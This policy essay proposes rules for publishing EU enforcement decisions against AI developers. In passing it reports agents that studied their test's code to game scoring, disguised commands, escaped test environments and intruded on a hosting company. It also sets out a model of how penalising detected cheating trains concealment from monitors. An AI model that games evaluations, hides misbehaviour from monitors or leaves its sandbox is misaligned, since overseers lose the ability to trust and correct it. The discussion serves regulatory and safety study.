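Both laws follow the Senate committee staff's reasoning about section 6(b), that companies report more when their reports stay private. Unlike the CPSC's rules, they give outsiders a published promise to compare with a developer's conduct. But an aggregated report can't put pressure on any particular company. It also may not hide identities well, since only a handful of companies build the largest models and a distinctive incident could point to one of them.

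### Federal tests without published results

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration had refused to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how the government tests a model or what happens after a bad result.

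Agencies have reasons to keep some findings secret. A test that shows how to make a model write a cyberweapon is dangerous to publish, and developers may share less if they expect competitors to read the results. Federal records law also protects confidential business information that companies give the government. That protection is weaker for officials' own conclusions, though officials could withhold those under other exemptions, such as the one for national security.

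None of these reasons justifies keeping the procedure secret. The FDA blacks out trade secrets in its refusal letters but publishes its rules for approving drugs, and the EAC publishes the test plan and certificate for each voting system. If the framework works well, secrecy also hurts developers, because they can't point to a public result when someone claims their model is unsafe.

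## A disclosure rule for AI model enforcement, clause by clause

The EU's rules on AI models let the Commission publish all of its decisions or none of them. This choice matters more than in most fields because the AI Act gives citizens no right to sue a developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that enforcement falls almost entirely on the AI Office and national authorities. If they keep a finding private, a lawsuit will rarely reveal it.

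A rule with nine clauses could settle the question in advance.

| Clause | What the rule requires | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Publish every decision that ends a formal case, including closures | Judgment |
| 2. Names | Name the developer and the model versions in breach; a cleared company chooses | Measured effects |
| 3. Detail | Publish the reasoned decision, without the file or the monitoring methods | Single cases |
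| 4. Timing | Short notice after 10 working days; full decision after the fix, or after 90 days at the latest | Measured effects for waiting until the decision, judgment for the rest |
| 5. Reply | Publish the company's answer; only a judge can stop release | Single cases |
| 6. Correction | Announce a successful appeal within 5 working days, through the same channels | Single cases |
| 7. Register | Keep one searchable list, and send each notice to those who need it | A survey and single cases |
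| 8. Self-reports | Keep incident reports private and waive the fine for prompt ones | Judgment |
| 9. Follow-up | Test the fix six months later and publish the result | Single cases |

The measured effects come from other fields. Johnson found that naming one factory cut violations at others nearby, but there are too few AI developers for a similar study. Every number of days in the rule is a judgment.

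### What others have proposed

Most proposals from 2026 would have developers or outside evaluators publish, and few would have the regulator do it. One exception is *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, which asked unsuccessfully that the Commission be required to publish a redacted summary of each model evaluation. *Consultation Response* (2026), from the trade association CCIA Europe, sought tighter limits on who could read the case file and did not ask for any publication.

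The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would have the Commerce Department publish its final emergency orders against dangerous models and the largest developers publish redacted reports by licensed outside assessors. Incident reports would stay confidential, but Congress would receive anonymous yearly totals.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work inside a developer with the access an employee would have, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish test summaries and regular risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

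These reports would describe how well a developer manages risk in general. An enforcement finding covers only whether the developer broke the law, so the two can coexist. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that policing disclosure can draw enforcement staff away from worse conduct. That is a reason to start with documents the regulator has to write anyway.

### Which decisions, and whose names

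A regulator could publish only its fines, only fines above a certain sum, or every final decision. A cutoff would work badly in AI, because developers with large legal teams would know the figure and bargain to stay below it. OSHA used a cutoff, but employers did not know what it was.

The rule covers closures because they help other developers learn what the law allows, such as how far the research exemption reaches. But a published closure reveals an investigation that the company may have kept quiet. The rule therefore lets a cleared company choose whether to be named. If it declines, the regulator publishes only its reasoning. Some readers will guess the name, but a correct guess does little harm to a company the regulator has cleared. The regulator must also state whether it closed the case because it found no breach, lacked evidence or had more urgent work.

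The rule should treat urgent orders separately. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it formally opens a case. CCIA Europe wanted this power removed, while the Future of Life Institute wanted it confirmed for models already on sale. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a provisional order could last up to 45 days, and only congressional committees would receive a copy. Limiting disclosure this way is reasonable for a model that nobody outside the company uses. If customers already depend on the model, they will notice when it disappears, so the regulator should publish a short notice that day.

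The rule names the developer when there is a breach. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes an alternative for incident reports about AI agents, which is to use categories broad enough that each contains many reports. That can work for common accidents, but there are so few leading developers that "an American company's agent escaped a test" might fit two or three of them, and customers would suspect them all. News of the FCA's life insurance review hurt uninvolved insurers in the same way.

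Naming the developer may do it little harm. Clearview AI's police customers stayed despite published findings against it, and Armour and colleagues found no measurable reputational loss when the victims were third parties. Many AI developers sell to businesses and governments, which won't switch as easily as a shopper changes brands because they have contracts to honour and software built around one model. These customers can still act on precise information, so the notice should list the affected model versions and any steps customers need to take. A purchasing department could then question the supplier before renewing.

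Developers also replace models within months, so a finding can concern a version that nobody uses any more. The U.S. House of Representatives bill addresses this for emergency orders, which would also cover any model made by modifying the named one and any later model trained largely on its outputs. A published finding should likewise state whether the successor shares the fault, because replacing the model doesn't correct a fault in the company's procedures.

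Under the rule, the regulator does not name employees or complainants. Businesses that build on a developer's model depend on that developer, and the Future of Life Institute warned that they could lose access or favourable prices if they complained. The final EU regulation protects confidential information in general but has no explicit provision for complainants' identities. The regulator should also check that the technical details in a decision don't identify a complainant, for example by describing a fault that only one customer could have seen.

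### How much to publish

The rule should require publication of the reasoned decision, with some parts redacted. A summary would not be enough. Amazon's rivals, for example, learned almost nothing from the Luxembourg orders without the 127 pages of reasoning behind them. Publishing the whole file would go too far, as the court held in *AFL-CIO v. FEC*.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, gives a reason for withholding some details that applies only to AI. A developer often corrects a model by training it further and withholding the reward whenever a monitor, usually another model, catches it cheating. Suppose that successful cheating earns 1 and costs k. The monitor catches open cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with probability d₂, and concealment costs a further c. Open cheating then pays 1 − d₁ − k on average, and concealed cheating pays 1 − d₂ − c − k. Training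 therefore favours concealed over open cheating whenever

d₁ − d₂ > c

Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 60 percent of concealed cheating, with k at 0.05 and c at 0.1. The expected reward is 0.05 for open cheating and 0.25 for concealed cheating. Honest work earns no reward on a task the model can't solve, so the model learns to conceal its cheating. The penalty would remove the cheating only if the monitor caught more than 85 percent of concealed cheating.

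A published description of the monitor could teach later models how to avoid it, which would lower d₂ or c. Models look for such information. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents read the paper and code behind their test to work out how it would score them. Hochberg therefore recommends leaving out any detail of a monitor that a model could use to evade it. A decision can state what the monitor missed and for how long without including the monitor's instructions, thresholds or test questions.

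The sealed report on Georgia's voting machines showed that, to guard against human attackers, "after the repair" has to mean after customers have installed it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair every copy at once, but old copies of a model released for download will stay vulnerable indefinitely. For downloadable models, the regulator may have to withhold the method of attack permanently and publish only its effect.

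A disclosure rule has to say who decides what to redact. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the July incident from inside OpenAI, their agreement let the company redact almost any nonpublic information. Charnock and colleagues want narrower grounds for redaction, and they want evaluators to control the text and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let developers redact reports about themselves if they justify the redactions in writing, and would give officials 30 days to review any redaction that another official challenges.

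Under the rule proposed here, the regulator decides what to redact after hearing from the company, and states the reason at each redaction. Officials will sometimes underestimate what competitors can infer from a small detail, as companies will argue, but a company that redacts findings about itself can remove details that are merely embarrassing. Tesla's blacked-out crash narratives show how extensive such redactions can be.

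### When to publish

The regulator could publish when it opens a case, when it sends preliminary findings, when it decides, or only if the company fails to fix the problem. As critics of the FCA's plan pointed out, naming companies when a case opens harms many that never face a finding, so the rule has the regulator wait until it decides, unless the case is already public or people need a warning.

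The most tempting alternative, conditional publication as in the PCAOB's 12-month rule, deters little unless inspections are frequent, and outsiders have barely begun to look inside AI developers. METR made the first such visit in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

The regulator therefore delays only the technical detail while the company fixes the problem. It publishes a short notice ten working days after the decision and the full text after an independent check of the repair. The 90-day limit applies even if the company has withdrawn the model, so the company can't end the matter that way, as ES&S did by giving up its certificate. The EU's incident reports already work in stages, with the likely cause first and the root cause in the final report, according to *Open Problems in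 AI Incident Governance* (2026).

A company that repairs a fault overnight may object that it gets the same notice as one that stalls. The notice should give the repair date, which rewards speed a little. The rule doesn't cover weaknesses that broke no law. For example, METR found a bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored at Anthropic, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. A regulator would have had no reason to name the company. If evaluators become a permanent presence inside developers, it would make sense to give them a year to fix such weaknesses privately.

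### Replies, courts and corrections

The European Commission's draft gave developers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The final text gives at least 21 days, which the Commission can extend on a reasoned request. That seems enough for most cases. The disclosure rule adds a right to have a short response published with both the notice and the decision, so that readers see the dispute in one place.

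During the ten working days before the notice, a company can ask a judge to stop the release. Applying does not automatically delay publication, because otherwise every company would apply and a warning could wait for weeks, as it can under section 6(b). But the judge might not rule until after the company's name is out. A court could hide the name while it considers the application, provided there is a time limit, such as the 30 days in US product safety law. The limit is needed because these cases can take a long time. Company Doe's case stayed secret for nine months before the judge ruled.

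Appeals on the merits take years, and some will succeed. The rule requires the regulator to announce the result through the same channels as the original notice and to state which findings survived. Luxembourg's court annulled Amazon's fine but agreed with most of the findings, so announcing only the annulment would have misled readers as much as announcing nothing. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Commerce Department to publish an order that it rescinded itself, but if a court set the order aside, the bill would require only a notice to congressional committees within seven days.

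Corrections don't reach everyone who read the accusation. Darren Grimes won his appeal but was still known for the fine. That is another reason to wait for a decision before publishing names, and to leave out the names of individuals.

### A register that people can use

Data protection officers in the UK struggled to search reprimands by topic, and the EAC's list shows "withdrawn" without a link to the investigation. A register for AI cases should let readers search by developer, model and type of breach. Each entry should show when the company first knew of the problem, when it told the regulator, when the regulator decided, and what happened on appeal.

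Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that a sweeping federal database of AI incidents would burden companies and could backfire. This is a strong objection to databases that require every developer to report every fault, but a register of the regulator's own decisions would require nothing more from companies.

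A public record of enforcement findings will also contain less than public incident databases. Those databases already favour dramatic failures that hurt English-speaking consumers, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), because somebody has to notice a harm, blame it on AI, record it and report it. Enforcement findings also depend on which cases the regulator chooses to pursue, so a company with no entries may be careful or may never have been investigated. *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that a useful record would count the incidents that developers contained as well as those they did not. The regulator could publish that count each year without names, alongside the number of cases it opened and closed.

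The regulator should send each notice directly to the other developers and to government buyers, because few people visit a register unprompted. Many British public bodies outside central government, for example, hardly knew about the ICO's reprimands.

### Companies that report themselves

Proposals differ most over self-reporting. The U.S. House bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident in confidence. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that EU reporting duties cover every type of incident, with legal protection for those that disclose. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites European aviation, where the law requires reports but protects the people who make them and removes their names from the reports.

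The rule keeps the incident report private, as section 6(b) does for manufacturers, but not the regulator's conclusion. A developer that reports on time pays no fine for the incident unless it was reckless, and the regulator credits it in the notice for coming forward. Failing to report is a separate breach.

A developer may still prefer not to report an incident. Suppose bad publicity would cost it 100 million euros, and one in five prompt reports leads to a published finding of a breach. Reporting then costs an expected 20 million. If outsiders uncover one in four hidden incidents, silence costs an expected 25 million before any fine, so the company reports. If they uncover only one in ten, silence costs 0.1 × (100 million + fine), so reporting is cheaper only if the fine exceeds 100 million. The AI Act allows fines that large only for developers with a turnover above about 3.3 billion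 euros.

Nobody knows what share of incidents outsiders discover, since the hidden ones leave no record, but outsiders have found some important ones. OpenAI recognised its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. *Deviant Machines* describes a dataset that Transluce, an AI research organisation, built from public traces. The dataset moved the earliest known agent activity from May 2026 back to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025.

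One company's disclosure can also prompt another to look for incidents of its own. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter US Representative Greg Casar sent to the company (Casar, 2026). It found an incident from April that had gone unnoticed for about three months. This is a single case, and Anthropic might have searched anyway, but it is the closest AI parallel to the effect of OSHA's press releases on neighbouring workplaces.

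### Whether the fix worked

NHTSA reopened the Autopilot question on the day it published its findings, and found crashes in cars that already had the update. Developers of AI models also need to check whether a fix worked, for an additional reason. If a developer penalises a model for misbehaviour that its monitor detects, detections can fall because the model has stopped misbehaving or because it has learned to hide the misbehaviour.

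Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which researchers had penalised coding models using probes, tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In 119 runs the probe score ended up low. In 75 of those, the model's pass rate on the one test it could see was still more than 10 percentage points higher than its pass rate on the full set. A second check with a frozen copy of the original model left 67 runs, 33 of which had such a gap. The gap doesn't prove that a model cheated, and large gaps were less common where the penalties were higher. But the results show that a low monitor score is poor evidence of a repair.

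The follow-up should therefore use a monitor that played no part in training or in choosing the final version. This monitor and the developer's own have to be calibrated against each other before their results are compared. If the independent monitor then flags more cheating, the model may have learned to hide its misbehaviour from the developer's monitor. The tester also needs records that the model can't alter. The July agents disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators examined, though OpenAI said none of the tampering it saw affected the logs used by its graders and monitors.

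The published result should state whether the developer penalised the behaviour or removed what had rewarded it. Under the U.S. House bill, an outside assessor would give an opinion on the planned corrections within a week of receiving them, but the public would be entitled only to the original assessment. A developer may object that companies will train against an official test. The regulator can reduce that risk by changing the test each time and publishing the pass or fail result with a general description.

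### One case under the rule

Larkfield is an invented European developer with a turnover of 4 billion euros. During a test, one of its agents, running on a model called L4, gets onto the internet and wipes a hosting company's customer data. Staff block the agent two days later and tell no one. We assume that this counts as a serious incident and that the research exemption doesn't apply, which the Commission has yet to settle.

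| Date | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2027 | The agent leaves its test environment | Nothing |
| March 8 | The hosting company complains to the AI Office | Nothing |
| May 3 | The Commission opens a case and sends preliminary findings | Nothing |
| May 24 | Larkfield's 21 days to reply end | Nothing |
| June 28 | The Commission finds a breach and fines Larkfield 12 million euros | Nothing |
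| July 12 | Short notice | The company, the model, the breach, the fine and Larkfield's answer |
| September 13 | Full decision, a week after an outside tester confirms the repair | The reasoning, with marked redactions |
| March 13, 2028 | Follow-up report | Whether the repair still works in L4's successor |
| March 14, 2030 | The EU's General Court upholds the breach but halves the fine | The judgment |
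| March 21, 2030 | Update | Which findings stand, and the new fine |

Larkfield corrects one date in its reply and argues that a test fault isn't a reportable incident. The Commission accepts the correction but rejects the argument, and its rejection is the part other developers most need to read.

By July 12 Larkfield has also marked the passages of the decision that it wants kept secret. The Commission agrees to remove the monitor's settings and the route the agent took out of the test environment, but refuses to remove an email in which a manager advised against reporting. Larkfield objects within the week it is allowed, and the Commission gives it another week's notice before disclosure. The dispute ends in early August, while the engineers are still working, so it doesn't delay the full decision.

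L4 is gone by the follow-up, so the tester examines its successor and the company's reporting procedure. The agents stay inside their test environment, but the staff take three days to pass a practice alarm to management. The report gives both results, and the delay matters more because Larkfield's breach was a failure to report.

**If the Commission publishes nothing,** Larkfield pays the 12 million euro fine in private. The hosting company may never learn the reasons, and other developers don't learn that escapes during tests can be reportable. Larkfield could appeal, but the EU's courts publish notices of new cases, so an appeal would probably reveal the fine. Paying a fine it thinks is wrong may be Larkfield's cheapest option, and then no court would test the Commission's reading of the law. Secrecy can also reduce trust in the regulator. In September 2026 groups from the American left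 and right jointly asked the Trump administration to release its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

**If the Commission names Larkfield at the opening,** the public hears on May 3, ten weeks before the short notice. Larkfield did break the law, so most of its loss comes earlier. But the hole in its test environment may still be open, and attackers now know where to look. If the Commission had found no breach, Larkfield would have spent those weeks defending itself to customers for something it hadn't done. If the Commission closed cases at the FCA's rate, this would happen to about six in ten of the developers it named.

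The one real advantage of early naming is that other developers could search their own logs ten weeks sooner, as Anthropic searched its logs after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission could get most of that benefit by sending every developer an alert on May 3 that describes the kind of escape and what to look for, without naming Larkfield. Some recipients would guess the company, but that would do less harm than a public accusation, and it is worth accepting if other companies' agents might be escaping in the same way.
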